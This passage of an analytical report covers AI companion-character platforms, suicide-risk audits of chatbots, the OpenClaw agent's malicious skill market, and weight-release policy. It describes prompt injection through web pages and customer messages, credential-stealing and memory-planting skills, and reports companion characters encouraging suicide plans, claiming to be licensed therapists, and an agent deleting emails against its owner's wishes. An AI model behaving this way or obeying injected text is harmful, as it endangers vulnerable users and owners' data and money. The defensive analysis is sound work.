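The platform also has to make a character seem to remember. A language model keeps nothing between requests, so the software stores the conversation and sends the recent part with each new message, perhaps with a few pinned facts from earlier chats. The character can then ask about a user's sick dog a week after the user mentioned it. But the model also bases each reply on this growing text, so after 200 romantic messages its most likely reply is also romantic.

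OpenAI's custom GPTs have a similar form and can include files and tools. According to OpenAI's *GPTs in ChatGPT*, they don't use saved memory or earlier conversations. Their builders can't read users' conversations. This protects privacy, but a builder whose GPT gives a teenager dangerous advice will find out only if somebody complains.

In early December 2026, Character.AI was the only one of the three that still let any member of the public publish a character. *Character.AI Reviews, Pricing & Alternatives*, a software directory entry updated this autumn, still lists character creation among the platform's features.

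| Platform | Can people still publish new characters? | What happens next |
|---|---|---|
| Character.AI | Yes | A new owner is due to take over around 31 December |
| Meta's AI Studio | No, and since 10 August 2026 they can't edit old ones either | Existing characters keep running on newer models |
| OpenAI's custom GPTs | Not from personal accounts; some business and school workspaces still allow it | OpenAI is replacing GPTs with plugins, and plans to retire those in most affected Enterprise workspaces on 11 December |

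### The death of Sewell Setzer

Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old from Florida, died by suicide in February 2024. That October his mother, Megan Garcia, sued Character.AI. Her complaint alleges that he had spent months talking to characters on the site, mainly one based on Daenerys Targaryen from *Game of Thrones*, and that some of the conversations were sexual. It also alleges that he lost sleep, withdrew from his family and from sport, and told the character about suicidal thoughts, which it later brought up again. In their last exchange, he told the character that he could come home to her right away, and it replied by urging him to do so.

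Character.AI contested the suit. Other families brought similar cases, and in early 2026 the company settled them for an undisclosed sum, as Harrison Dupré (2026) reports in *A Huge Cache of Underage Goon Fodder Is Being Auctioned Off*. No trial tested the allegations, and a child already in distress may turn to a chatbot because of it, so it is unclear how much the conversations contributed to his death. But a company doesn't need proof of causation to see that a service it offered to 13-year-olds shouldn't have sexual conversations with them, or answer talk of suicide by staying in character.

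On 29 October 2025, Character.AI said it would end open-ended chat for under-18s by 25 November. Until then, it limited them to two hours a day and planned to lower that limit, according to Neowin's *Character.AI to end open-ended chats for under-18s*. Teenagers could still make videos and stories with characters. The company's announcement, quoted by K-12 Dive, cited questions about how open-ended chat might affect teenagers "even when content controls work perfectly". This is a significant concession because a filter can remove sexual messages without stopping a lonely teenager from talking to a character late into the night.

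A year later the company filed for bankruptcy. *An Update on Character.ai* (2026) attributes the filing to "legal, regulatory, and operational headwinds". *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026) names Smirks and Pangs Acquisition LLC as the winning bidder for the platform, with an offer of over $32 million. The court scheduled a hearing on the sale for 7 and 8 December.

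The sale could also transfer users' stored chats to a company incorporated last month. Attorneys general from 42 states moved to block it, and they say the data include chats from more than 21 million American accounts, 2.1 million of them belonging to minors (Harrison Dupré, 2026, *Bankrupt Chatbot Startup Looking to Sell Troves of Child Data*). Character.AI says that no under-18 accounts will transfer, and that adults will keep their characters and chat histories. Adults' private messages, such as those about a marriage, would therefore pass to the new company unless they delete their accounts first.

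### What Reuters found at Meta

In August 2025, Reuters reported on an internal Meta document of more than 200 pages that set out what the company's chatbots could say. The guidelines allowed chatbots to have "romantic or sensual" conversations with children and comment on their attractiveness. A Meta spokesperson told Fortune (2025) that the examples were inaccurate and that the company had removed them. Because the fault lay in the company's own standards, a character could have flirted with a child even if its creator had written an innocent persona.

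Two weeks later, Reuters reported that Meta's apps had hosted dozens of flirtatious characters based on Taylor Swift, Scarlett Johansson and other celebrities without their consent. Users had made many of them, but a Meta employee had made at least three. Some insisted they were the real person, and some produced intimate pictures of the star on request. One, based on a 16-year-old actor, produced a shirtless image of him. Meta said its tools should not have made such pictures and that it had failed to enforce its own policies. It deleted about a dozen of the characters shortly before the story appeared.

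Meta's existing rules should have covered this. When AI Studio opened in 2024, its usage policy let people create AI versions only of themselves, according to Tech.co's *Meta Launches Tool to Create Digital AI Doppelgängers*. Meta allowed labelled parodies, but Reuters found celebrity characters without the label.

Meta then tightened its rules for minors, first promising that its chatbots would avoid sexual role-play with them (*Meta, OpenAI Reinforce Guardrails*). In October 2025 it announced controls that would let parents switch off one-on-one chats with AI characters (Ortutay, 2025, *With half of teens regularly turning to AI companions*). In January 2026 it suspended teenagers' access to characters worldwide until it had a revised version. *Meta Pauses Teen Access to AI Characters* (Diallo, 2026) reports that the new characters would stick to topics such as education, sport and hobbies.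 The suspension came a week before Meta was due to stand trial in Los Angeles over harm to children (The Atlanta Journal-Constitution, 2026), so legal pressure may have affected the timing.

### Kind characters and hostile ones

A persona can make a model depart from its usual behaviour because the model tries to respond as that character would. Training a model for role-play can further weaken its safety. *Beware of Your Po!* (2025) reports that Llama-3-8B-Instruct's average score on three safety tests fell from 95.1 to 83.3 after role-play training with a low-rank adapter. Safety also declined with benign roles, including one based on Stephen Hawking.

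The most detailed audit suggests that the wording of the persona matters less than one might expect. Liao, Lim and colleagues, from Singapore's media regulator and the research group FAR.AI, ran 960 conversations of 20 turns each with publicly available chatbots. A language model played six people in suicidal crisis, including a teenage boy, a teenage girl and an elderly widow. The person was planning suicide in half of the conversations and had suicidal thoughts but no plan in the rest. Another model, GPT-5.4, counted harmful behaviours in the replies, such as encouraging the plan or discouraging professional help.

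| System | Conversations with five or more harmful behaviours | Average number, suicidal thoughts | Average number, planning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Character.AI, therapist character | 92.5% | 12.2 | 17.9 |
| Character.AI, best-friend character | 85.0% | 10.6 | 21.2 |
| Replika | 76.7% | 6.0 | 18.0 |
| Grok 4.3 | 82.5% | 8.9 | 15.1 |
| GPT-5.5 | 16.7% | 3.0 | 1.3 |

A third Character.AI character, described as a bully, had a rate of 86.7%, between the rates for the friend and the therapist. A moderator who judged the three by name and deleted only the bully would have left the problem in place. Claude Sonnet 5 had the lowest rate, 10.0%.

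Six experts checked the definitions of harmful behaviour but not GPT-5.4's verdicts, which may favour a model from the same company. The simulated people also sometimes used Singlish, which some of the chatbots may handle badly. Still, neither problem is likely to explain a gap between 17% and 85%.

The researchers couldn't tell whether the companion apps did badly because of their training, their hidden instructions or something else in the product. A second study points to agreeableness, since a companion that always takes the user's side will also support harmful plans. Juneja and Lomidze (2026), in *Persona-Grounded Safety Evaluation of AI Companions in Multi-Turn Conversations*, collected 1,586 exchanges with Character.AI and judged 35.7% of the replies harmful. The figure was 60.3% when a character responded supportively to a user who had expressed a risky intention. Open hostility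 was much less of a problem.

### Characters that pose as therapists

The therapist character's poor result matters because people may trust it more. One of the lawsuits against Character.AI, quoted by 404 Media, claims that "trained psychotherapist" characters misrepresent their professional status and so help convince customers that they are dealing with real people. A small-print disclaimer that everything is made up doesn't help much if the character claims to have a licence when asked.

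In the Singapore audit, companion apps' replies took the place of professional care an average of 2.0 times per conversation, rising to 5.8 once the user was planning suicide. A third of the experts disagreed with the researchers' definition of that behaviour, so the exact counts are uncertain. The increase is still worrying, because people most need someone else to step in when they are planning suicide.

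### Popularity and intensity

A catalogue that ranks characters by messages rather than users would encourage builders who want an audience to make characters that draw many messages from each user. Suppose a cookery character has 1,000 users who each send eight messages, and a jealous boyfriend character has 100 users who each send 200. The boyfriend would rank first, with 20,000 messages to the cook's 8,000, even though the cook has ten times as many users.

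These numbers are invented, and platforms disclose little about how they rank characters, so the size of this effect is unknown. Harrison Dupré reports that popular characters on Character.AI included "Cold Mafia Husband" and various "Hot Teacher" bots. Users may like such characters, but some complained that characters made sexual advances in conversations that had nothing to do with sex, which suggests that those users got more intensity than they wanted. Futurism, where she works, also reported that Character.AI had emailed underage users to recommend characters based on school shooters. Character.AI was responsible for those recommendations, even though other people had built the characters, because it sent the emails.

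### What longer conversations reveal

*CompanionSafe* (Liao, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested how ten models behave when they play a companion in conversations of different lengths. It set up 1,300 combinations of user, character and situation, in which another model played the user and pressed for a particular harmful response. On average, the tested models gave that response in 9.8% of conversations with one exchange, 19.7% of those with three and 28.1% of those with seven. Only about a sixth of the failures in the seven-exchange conversations began with the first reply, so a tester who asks a single question would miss most of them.

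This is often taken to mean that safeguards wear down. The figures don't quite show that, because a longer conversation also gives the model more chances to fail. If every exchange carried the same independent risk, the share of failures after seven would be

1 − (1 − 0.098)⁷ = 51%

which is well above the real 28.1%. Some situations were probably much harder than others, though, and averaging over them could hide a gradual weakening. Seven exchanges are also a poor guide to seven months.

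Closed models had no clear advantage over open-weight ones. Average failure rates ranged from 3.8% (GPT-5.6 Luna) to 40.6% (Doubao Seed 2.0 Lite) for closed models, and from 7.0% (MiMo V2.6 Pro) to 43.2% (Qwen3-32B) for open-weight models. A platform's choice of model therefore makes a large difference even before users write any personas. *CAREBench* (2026), a set of child-safety tests, also found large differences between models, with failure rates from 2.3% for Claude Fable 5 to 58.0% for GPT-5.4.

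### What users would lose

Some people benefit from these characters. In *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness*, Julian De Freitas and colleagues found that talking to an AI companion made people feel less lonely, about as much as talking to another person and more than watching YouTube videos. Maples and colleagues (2024) surveyed 1,006 students who used Replika, and 3% said it had halted their suicidal thoughts. The survey had no comparison group and would have missed people who had quit the app because it made them feel worse. Replika may still have helped these students, even if it handles crises as badly as the Singapore audit found.

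Most users probably want something light. Many people enjoy using Character.AI for role-play, storytelling and creative writing, according to a software directory's summary of 500 App Store reviews from October 2026.

Strict review would threaten legitimate characters. Fiction often deals with murder, abuse and despair, and a drama teacher who builds a Hamlet for her class needs a character that talks about wanting to die. A moderator with a list of banned topics would delete him, and a company afraid of lawsuits might too, whatever courts eventually decide about whether a character's replies count as protected speech. People could also lose parodies of politicians, and an abuse survivor could lose a character she built to practise confronting the man who hurt her.

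The objection is much stronger against rules about which subjects a character can discuss than against rules about how it treats the user. For example, a Hamlet character can recite his soliloquy about suicide and still break character when a student writes that she feels the same way and has made a plan.

### Reviewing characters and removing them

Reviewing characters before listing them would catch the most blatant cases. Futurism's reporters found characters on Character.AI that were openly dedicated to paedophilia, self-harm and coaching for eating disorders, and a moderator could have spotted those from the name and description. But checking every character by hand would be expensive. At two minutes each, ten million characters would take about 333,000 hours, or 167 people working for a year. A platform could avoid most of that work by reviewing a character only when strangers start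 using it.

The friendly character in the Singapore audit showed that reading the form isn't enough, so the platform would also have to test how each character behaves. A test could cost about $6. This assumes 120 simulated conversations, the number each character got in the audit, and 100,000 tokens per conversation, including the simulated user and the judge, at the $0.50 per million tokens assumed earlier for a hosted open-weight model. Honest builders would wait perhaps an hour for approval. The platform would have to repeat the test after each edit, because a dishonest builder could submit a harmless character and rewrite it afterwards.

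Limits on personas work best when they are narrow. A rule that no character may claim to be a licensed therapist barely restricts honest builders, and software can check compliance by asking the character whether it is licensed. Builders can get around the rule by calling the character a "wise listener", but the character then no longer claims a profession's authority.

Reporting and removal can deal with characters that review misses, but the builder can make a copy in minutes unless the company also acts against the account. The bigger weakness is that somebody has to complain first. A user who is in love with a character won't report it, and someone whose likeness a stranger has used may never find out. A rival or an angry fan can also file false reports against an honest builder, so a musician whose character is removed needs a way to appeal.

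### Consent for likenesses

Meta's *Authentic Identity Representation* prohibits using someone's name or likeness to deceive others, and speaking in another person's voice without authorisation. But moderators can't tell from this rule whether the person agreed. The Oversight Board, which reviews Meta's decisions about content, examined a case in which the company had left up a sexualised AI video partly because the person shown hadn't reported it. The Board concluded that Meta should treat AI impersonation as non-consensual by default, which it said would especially help people who aren't famous.

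In July 2026, Meta released an image tool that let people generate pictures from any public Instagram account by typing its name. Account holders were included unless they opted out. The performers' union SAG-AFTRA was among the critics (Kotzer, 2026, *Meta Removes Latest AI Integration On Instagram Following SAG-AFTRA Backlash*). Meta withdrew the feature within days and admitted that it had "missed the mark" (Miller, 2026, *Meta shuts down AI tool after backlash over public Instagram accounts*).

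Another Meta product already has a gentler design. Meta's *How to create images and videos of yourself or others* explains that people who appear in a posted video get a notification, and that they can view and delete even unpublished drafts that include them. They can act only after someone has depicted them, which may be too late if the result is humiliating.

Platforms could require a real person's consent before publishing a character based on them. A musician who makes a character of himself could prove his identity in a minute by logging in to his own account. For other characters, software could compare the name with a list of public figures and hold back any match until that person agrees or a moderator accepts the character as parody. This would delay satire. The check would also miss people who aren't on the list, such as a girl in the user's class, and a famous singer who is described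 but not named. Platforms still need a quick way for these people to complain.

### Age checks and time limits

Asking for a date of birth stops only children who answer truthfully. Character.AI therefore combined its own model, which estimates a user's age, with outside services such as Persona. Meta also looks for teenagers who claim to be adults, according to The Decoder's *Meta shuts down AI character access for minors*. Neither company's announcement gives an error rate. Bloomberg Government's *Character.AI Age Limit Sparks Doubt It Will Solve Chatbot Issues* (2025) reported that child-safety advocates praised Character.AI's ban, while others questioned how the checks would work.

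These checks cause problems for adults too. In recent App Store reviews of Character.AI, users often complained about face scans and identity documents, and some said they couldn't get in at all. Adults also have reason to hesitate before giving a passport photograph to a company that might go bankrupt. A determined teenager can get around the checks by asking an older relative to do the face scan, or by switching to another app. Teenagers can also install free role-play software such as SillyTavern and connect it to a downloaded model, which involves no checks.

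Even a perfect age check would protect only children. In the Singapore audit, the worst average result came from the bully character talking to the elderly widow. *Beyond Her* (2026) found that risk depended on the character's personality and on whether users were already depressed, lonely or anxious, and it recommends protections based on vulnerability. But a platform would have to ask new users about their mental health or infer it from their messages, and many people would find that more intrusive than showing a passport.

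Time limits are easier to apply and don't require a judgement about anyone's state of mind. They may help with lost sleep, but they do little to prevent a dangerous reply. At one exchange a minute, a two-hour limit still allows 120 exchanges, six times as many as in the Singapore conversations. A limit can also interrupt a novelist halfway through a scene, and a user can get around it with a second account. Character.AI kept its limit for under a month before ending open-ended chats for teenagers, so it learned little about whether the limit worked.

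### Responding to a crisis

Better crisis responses are possible. When the simulated user had suicidal thoughts, general chatbots referred the user to help 82.9% of the time, compared with 5.4% for the companion apps. But a referral isn't enough. Grok 4.3 recognised the crisis in 85.0% of its conversations and still produced five or more harmful behaviours in most of them. The platform has to stop the character from encouraging a suicide plan, as well as show a helpline number.

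*Simulating Psychological Risks in Human-AI Interactions* (2025) reports that general models responded worst to the early signs of a crisis, when a small nudge might do the most good, and better as the crisis became more explicit. The companion apps instead got worse at the planning stage. A filter that looks for the word "suicide" would also miss a suicidal boy who writes that he is coming home.

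A separate model can monitor the conversation and intervene. This should help because that model isn't playing a character, but existing models have trouble detecting subtle harm. *AICompanionBench* (Ren, Ebrahimi and Ma, 2026) tested 20 models on real conversations between people and AI companions. The better models caught explicit content, but they struggled with manipulation and flagged harmless chats. *CompanionSafe* trained a filter on the failures that its tests had exposed. The filter scored 68 out of 100 on a measure that combines the share of harmful replies caught with the share of alarms that are correct, while an existing open-weight filter scored 37. The new filter may do less well on conversations unlike those it was trained on.

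A false alarm here does little harm if the user only sees a short message with a helpline. The drama teacher's students could read it and go back to Hamlet. Locking the account or calling the police by mistake is much more harmful, so a platform should require stronger evidence before doing either. If a user insists that they are only writing a story, the character can accept this and still ask once, out of character, whether they are all right.

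### Audits by outsiders

The Singapore researchers didn't need Character.AI's permission because they used the same public websites as everyone else. They have released their method and made their data available to verified researchers. Such audits don't burden honest builders, and they let a parent or a regulator compare products whose makers all call them safe.

Companies can weaken audits without cheating. They change the models in companion apps without publishing version numbers, so a result from July may not describe the product in December. A company could also train its characters on the published test conversations until they pass, while the characters still handle conversations about eating disorders, which the audit didn't cover, just as badly. Auditors can keep some tests secret and repeat them every few months. To learn whether fewer people come to harm, they would also need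 records of real conversations and complaints, which they can't get from a public website.

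## Personal agents that act for their owner, and the markets for their add-ons

A character can only talk, but an agent can also delete emails, run programs and spend money. OpenClaw, an agent that people install on their own computers, spread very quickly in early 2026. By the start of February, criminals had put hundreds of password-stealing add-ons, called skills, on its market.

### What OpenClaw is made of

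OpenClaw, earlier called Clawdbot and then Moltbot, is an open-source program that connects a language model to its owner's messaging apps, mail, calendar and files. Suppose the potter texts it to ask whether an order has arrived. The model outputs a command to search her mailbox, and the program runs the search and texts her the model's answer. The program also gives the agent a lasting memory by saving notes about her and adding them to later requests.

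Owners often run the open program with a closed model. Antiy's *ClawHavoc*, a Chinese security company's report, describes a malicious skill that stole the settings file in which owners keep their keys for paid services such as Claude. An owner who uses Claude controls the program but depends on Anthropic for the model. She could connect Muse Glimmer instead and keep everything in her studio. The agent would have the same permissions and add-ons, so most of its risks have little to do with whether the model's weights are open.

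Owners find most of their skills on ClawHub, OpenClaw's public registry. Li, Wu and colleagues (2026) report in *Towards Secure Agent Skills* that Anthropic introduced the skill format in October 2025 and that several dozen agent products have adopted it. People can write skills without knowing how to program, because the instructions are in ordinary language. The potter could write a page about how she packs bowls, and the agent would follow it.

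### How an agent ends up harming its owner

OpenClaw's *Security* page (January 2026) lists what the agent can do, including running any command on the computer, changing files and sending messages. It warns that no setup is "perfectly secure". With permissions that broad, an ordinary mistake can do serious damage. *Context Matters* (Holzbauer, Schmidt and colleagues, 2026) mentions an owner whose agent deleted emails against her wishes.

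An attacker can also exploit those permissions without breaking into the computer, by hiding instructions in content that the agent will read, such as a web page or an email. This is called prompt injection. The model receives the owner's request, the skill and the web page as one long text, and cannot reliably tell whose instructions to follow. Palo Alto Networks' *OpenClaw (formerly Moltbot, Clawdbot) May Signal the Next AI Security Crisis* gives the example of an owner who asks for research and social media posts on a topic. If a page the agent reads contains hidden instructions, the agent could publish the owner's secrets in a post.

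A skill that is not malicious can still fetch a page that contains malicious instructions. Beurer-Kellner, Kudrinskii and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring the Emerging Threats of the Agent Skill Ecosystem*, found that 17.7% of ClawHub's skills fetch outside content. OpenClaw marks such content before passing it to the model, but the model may still follow instructions in it. According to OpenClaw Playbook's *OpenClaw Security*, an unofficial guide, OpenClaw's own threat model rates the remaining risk as high.

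To steal data in this way, an attacker needs an agent that can access private information, read text from strangers and send information out. The owner can block the theft by removing any one of these abilities, which is more dependable than telling the model to be careful.

With a malicious skill, the owner installs the attacker's instructions herself. *MalSkillBench* (2026) examined 703 such skills from ClawHub and found that 86% used the same trick. The listing promised something useful but said the owner or the agent first had to install another program, which was the real attack. A subtler skill posed as a weather assistant and stole the settings file that Antiy described. *ClawdPwned* found another that planted text in the agent's memory, where it could affect later tasks.

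Li and colleagues also blame the design of the format. An owner approves a skill once, and the approval covers whatever the skill does later. The skill can declare what access it needs, but the standard doesn't require the agent to enforce that limit. Someone who installs a weather skill therefore has no assurance that it will only report the weather.

### How many skills were malicious

Published counts run from 49 to 1,184, mainly because researchers searched different places and had different standards of proof.

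Koi (2026), a security company, audited all 2,857 skills on ClawHub around the start of February. It found 341 malicious skills and attributed 335 of them to one campaign, which it named ClawHavoc. By 16 February the registry had more than 10,700 skills, and Koi's count of malicious ones had risen to 824.

Antiy had already reported 1,184 packages on 5 February. Its figure is higher partly because it searched ClawHub's archive, which included skills the registry had since removed. Because it counted packages, it may also have counted several versions of one skill. Li and colleagues attribute all 1,184 to one coordinated campaign, but Antiy traced them to 12 accounts, two of which had uploaded 90% of the packages, and said the links between the accounts needed more study.

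In the same week, Beurer-Kellner and colleagues confirmed only 76 malicious skills among 3,984. Their scanner found critical problems in 534, but they checked flagged skills by hand and didn't have time to check them all, so 76 is a minimum.

In *Do Not Mention This to the User*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026) report the lowest rate. They studied 98,380 skills from two other registries in January, before most of the attack on ClawHub. They ran 4,287 suspicious skills on isolated systems with fake passwords as bait, reviewed the 762 that did something alarming, and confirmed 157 as malicious, more than half of them from one attacker. Each run lasted at most a minute, so they could have missed a skill that waited longer before acting. *MalSkills* (2026) later searched seven registries, including ClawHub, and confirmed 400 malicious skills.

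| Counted by | Where | Malicious skills | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Koi, about 1 February | All skills then on ClawHub | 341 of 2,857 | 11.9% |
| Koi, 16 February | ClawHub | 824 of over 10,700 | Under 8% |
| Antiy, 5 February | ClawHub's archive, including removed skills | 1,184 | Total not given |
| Beurer-Kellner and colleagues, 3 February | Skills ever on ClawHub | At least 76 of 3,984 | At least 1.9% |
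| *ClawdPwned* | ClawHub | 49 "likely malicious" of 2,556 | 1.9% |
| Liu and colleagues, January | skills.rest and skillsmp.com | 157 of 98,380 | 0.16% |
| *MalSkills* | Seven registries | 400 of 150,108 | 0.27% |

Koi's first figure, about one malicious listing in eight, best describes ClawHub at the start of February. Across the wider market, the share was well under 1%.

These counts of malicious listings are a poor guide to the damage because they don't measure how many people lost anything. Antiy found that 60 malicious packages from one account had 14,285 downloads, but attackers can inflate download figures. According to Li and colleagues, a campaign in July 2026 collected passwords and access keys from software developers' machines and reached more than 1.7 million installations before anyone disrupted it.

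### Why publishing was so cheap, and what changed

In February, anyone with a week-old account on the code-sharing site GitHub could publish an add-on, called a skill, on ClawHub without review. Attackers wrote one skill and uploaded it under dozens of names. Antiy thinks they used AI to write the long, professional-looking documentation. The attackers stored the malware elsewhere, so the files on ClawHub could look clean. VirusTotal's *From Automation to Infection* (2026) describes a fake "Yahoo Finance" skill that no antivirus engine flagged. It was one of 314 malicious skills from the same account.

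OpenClaw's creator, Peter Steinberger, quickly added a way to report skills, and the registry began hiding any skill that three users had reported. It also started sending new skills to VirusTotal, a service that checks files for malware. OpenClaw said it would block skills that VirusTotal classified as malicious and put a warning on suspicious ones. Judging by an error message quoted in a user's guide on ClawHub, the age requirement for GitHub accounts seems to have risen to 14 days, which delays a patient attacker by only a week.

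Between February and May, Unit 42, Palo Alto Networks' research team, still found five harmful skills that ClawHub hadn't blocked. Two used the old trick of requiring an extra program. Another had a file too large for many scanners to check. A fourth posed as a financial adviser and recommended products through links that earned its publisher a commission. This kind is hard for a malware scanner to judge because the harm is bad advice and the links work normally. ClawHub removed all five after Unit 42 reported them, and in June it added a scanner from Nvidia.

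### How well the scanners work

*After the Party* (Xiong and Zhang, September 2026) examined ClawHub after the rush. The site grew from 33,399 listings in March to 65,175 in June, although the number of new listings per month was already falling. In June, 78% of listings had no stars or comments, so other users' opinions were seldom any help. About 85% of the skills that the researchers could read showed signs of needing sensitive access, such as running commands or using the network. Such access can be legitimate, since a parcel-tracking skill, for example, has to use the network.

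Three scanners covered nearly every listing. One used a language model, another looked for suspicious patterns in the files, and the third was VirusTotal. Of the 61,990 listings that all three checked, at least one scanner flagged 24,148, but all three flagged only 446.

To see which flags were justified, two people with security experience judged 180 skills without seeing the scanners' results. They asked whether a skill raised a concern that a person should review, which is a much broader test than whether it was malicious. Two rates then describe each scanner:

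sensitivity = skills of concern that it flagged ÷ all skills of concern

precision = skills of concern that it flagged ÷ all skills that it flagged

| Scanner | Sensitivity | Precision | Share of acceptable skills it flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language model | 61% | 67% | 19% |
| Pattern matching | 22% | 75% | 5% |
| VirusTotal | 25% | 51% | 15% |

Half of VirusTotal's flags were false alarms by this standard, and it missed three-quarters of the skills that worried the reviewers. The reviewers would have flagged 24% of the skills that no scanner flagged. The 180 skills came from a pool of only 276 listings, none of which had changed since March, so the rates may differ for the registry as a whole.

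An owner who avoided every skill with at least one flag would rule out 39% of the listings that all three had checked, and could still install a skill that deserved a closer look. OpenClaw tells users that a Pass label "does not replace your own judgment".

Holzbauer and colleagues suggest reducing false alarms by comparing each flagged skill with the software project it belongs to. When they did this for 2,887 flagged skills from other sources, only 15 still looked suspicious. For example, a command that deletes servers is alarming by itself but makes sense in a project for managing servers. The comparison cost about a cent per skill. They left out ClawHub because its skills don't come with such projects, so its flags may be right more often. A determined attacker could also build a convincing project around a malicious skill.

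### Protecting the potter's order-handling agent

Suppose the potter connects OpenClaw to her shop so that it can answer customers, look up parcels and issue refunds. OpenClaw's security is designed for one trusted owner, and the project recommends separate agents with separate passwords for anyone who expects hostile users. Her customers are strangers, and any of them could put instructions for the agent in a message.

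Her best protection is to limit what the customer-facing agent can access. It needs her price list and a tool that shows the current customer's parcel, but not her mailbox or other customers' addresses. When someone asks for a refund, the agent can add the request to a list for her to approve, so a customer who manipulates the agent still can't get a refund without her approval.

If that becomes tedious, she could automate small refunds through a tool with fixed limits. It might return money only to the card that paid, never more than the price of the order, and no more than $100 a day in total. Ordinary software would enforce those limits, so no message could override them, and she could lose at most $100 a day to false refunds.

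Asking the owner for approval works best when it is rare. According to langcraft-flux's *Security & Permissions*, an unofficial guide, OpenClaw can ask before every command, only before unfamiliar ones, or never. If she gets 30 messages a day and each takes four actions, approving everything would mean 120 prompts a day, and she would soon approve them without reading them. If the agent asked only about refunds and deletions, she might get two or three prompts a day, few enough to check each one.

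She can isolate the agent by running it on a spare computer that has none of her banking details or family photographs. OpenClaw 2.0 also has a sandbox, a closed-off area for running untrusted code. But according to ClawBeat's *OpenClaw 2.0 pours glitter on slow-burning security dumpster fire* (2026), a summary of an article in The Register, the program stores passwords unencrypted and the sandbox is off by default, so she would have to turn it on.

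She can avoid malicious skills altogether by writing her own. Her packing rules and returns policy fit on a page, and if her shop software has an official connection for looking up orders, she may not need a stranger's skill. If she does want one, she should reject any that asks her to install something else first. She could scan it herself with OpenClaw's *ClawScan* (2026), but that means typing commands and installing Docker, a program for running software in isolation. *SKILLLITE* (Ou, Deng and colleagues, 2026) shows that even a small model can do a useful check when other software gathers the evidence first. The system took about 19 seconds per skill on a test that included the malicious skills Liu and colleagues had confirmed. A check like this would help her more if it were built into OpenClaw, so that she didn't have to install another tool.

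| Control | What the potter can do alone | What she needs from others |
|---|---|---|
| Narrow permissions | Give the agent its own mailbox and few tools | Shop and payment services that allow limited access |
| Approval | Confirm refunds and deletions | Nothing further |
| Isolation | Use a spare computer | Probably help with setting up a sandbox |
| Scanning | Read the registry's warnings | Better scanners, or technical help to run one |
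| Publisher identity | Look at the account's name and history | A registry that verifies names |
| Signing | Very little | Publishers who sign skills and a program that checks signatures |
| Recall | Delete the skill and change her passwords | A prompt warning that the skill is malicious |

She can't verify who is behind a publisher's name. In June 2026, a security company found that 23 of 1,508 skills were third-party skills with names that made them look official, according to DoNews' *ClawHub插件市场现23个冒名官方技能*. *Scope Squatting on ClawHub Exposes AI Supply Chain Risks* (Underhill, 2026) calls this practice scope squatting. There was no evidence of malicious code in the 23 skills, and ClawHub removed them and tightened its naming rules within days. Verified identities would also make it harder for a banned attacker to return under a new name. But strict identity checks would put off some honest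 hobbyists, so a registry could reserve the checks for skills that handle money or passwords.

Signing shows whether someone has altered a skill. The publisher signs each version with a secret key, and the owner's program checks the signature before installing the skill. This would help with a weakness that Holzbauer and colleagues found in two other registries, where 121 skills pointed to abandoned GitHub projects whose names a stranger could have taken over. But a criminal can sign a malicious skill too, and a signature doesn't cover anything the skill downloads later. The fake financial adviser fetched a new list of products each time it ran, so its publisher could change the recommendations after people had installed it.

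Recalling a skill after people have installed it is harder. OpenClaw's *Moderation and Account Safety* describes how ClawHub can hide or block a listing and ban its publisher, but the potter's copy stays in a folder on her own computer. Deleting it may not be enough, because some of the early malicious skills set up a scheduled task that kept running afterwards. She would also have to change every password the agent could reach. Koi offers a tool that checks installed skills against its list of malicious ones, but she would have to know about it and install it.

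OpenClaw could add a daily check that switches off any installed skill the registry has blocked. Some people run their own agent because they don't want a company to have that control, so they should be able to turn the check off. For everyone else, the check seems worth having, even though a false alarm could stop a shop's agent for a morning.

### What a hosted provider takes on

The provider of a hosted agent can do much of this work for the potter. A malicious add-on on Meta's Muse couldn't search her laptop, because the agent runs in the cloud. The provider can also remove an add-on for everyone at once and repair the program without waiting for owners to act. ClawBeat's *OpenClaw Completes Security Audit* (2026) reports that a security company confirmed 24 flaws in OpenClaw, none of them critical. The project fixed those it could act on, but the fixes protect only owners who install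 a new version.

The same skill can be much less dangerous on a hosted service. Li and colleagues point out that a skill runs in a sandbox on Anthropic's API but can have full access to the user's computer under Claude Code, the company's programming agent. Claude Code now has optional isolation settings. Bad add-ons still get into hosted markets. Liu and colleagues cite a study of 755,297 custom GPTs running on OpenAI's servers, 2,051 of which broke the rules. Those GPTs could give harmful answers or leak what a user typed, but they couldn't run programs on the user's computer.

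Tighter control can make add-ons less useful. OpenAI's ChatGPT plugins, launched in 2023, went through a compulsory review, ran on their developers' servers and could perform only the actions they had listed. Li and colleagues consider them much safer by design than skills. But writing a plugin required programming knowledge, and plugins couldn't describe a long procedure, such as how a shop handles a broken bowl. Few developers and users adopted them, and OpenAI closed them in April 2024. Skills succeeded partly because they dropped those restrictions.

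A hosted agent that reads customers' emails is still vulnerable to prompt injection, because it can treat a customer's text as an instruction. As with other hosted services, the provider would also handle the potter's customer messages and could withdraw the agent.

If she has no technical help, a hosted agent is probably the safer choice for handling orders, provided it can connect to her shop. Running OpenClaw makes more sense if she needs to keep messages on a computer in her studio and knows someone who can maintain it. In either case she should set the refund limits herself, since a provider with millions of customers won't know that a $400 refund is odd for a shop that mostly sells $30 mugs.

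## Choices about releasing weights, from licences to mandatory testing

A developer can't shut down every copy of a model after publishing its weights, so the decisions that matter most come before anyone downloads them. The table lists the options from least to most strict.

| Option | Who acts | Whom it can stop | Cost to a small builder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Licence terms | The developer, if necessary through the courts | Companies that keep to contracts | Reading the terms |
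| Removing harmful variants | Hosting sites | Casual users | An occasional wrongful removal |
| Staged release | The developer | Everyone outside the test group, until the weights are public | A wait of some weeks |
| Vetted access | The developer | People who fail the checks, as long as the weights stay private | An application, and perhaps a refusal |
| Mandatory testing | Governments and the testers they appoint | Developers under that government's law | A longer wait, and fewer strong models to download |
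| Ban | Governments | Businesses that obey the law | Higher prices, and rebuilding whatever used the model |

### Licences and removals

Z.ai's licence for GLM-5.3 places few restrictions on most users. According to noze, an Italian IT company that read the text, it copies the permissive MIT licence almost word for word and adds one condition. A company that sells access to the model, and whose group earns more than $10 billion in any twelve months, must pass a security review by Z.ai before using it commercially. Z.ai decides what the review covers. The potter wouldn't need the review, nor would a startup that builds assistants for 5,000 shops, but Amazon would if it wanted to sell access to the model.

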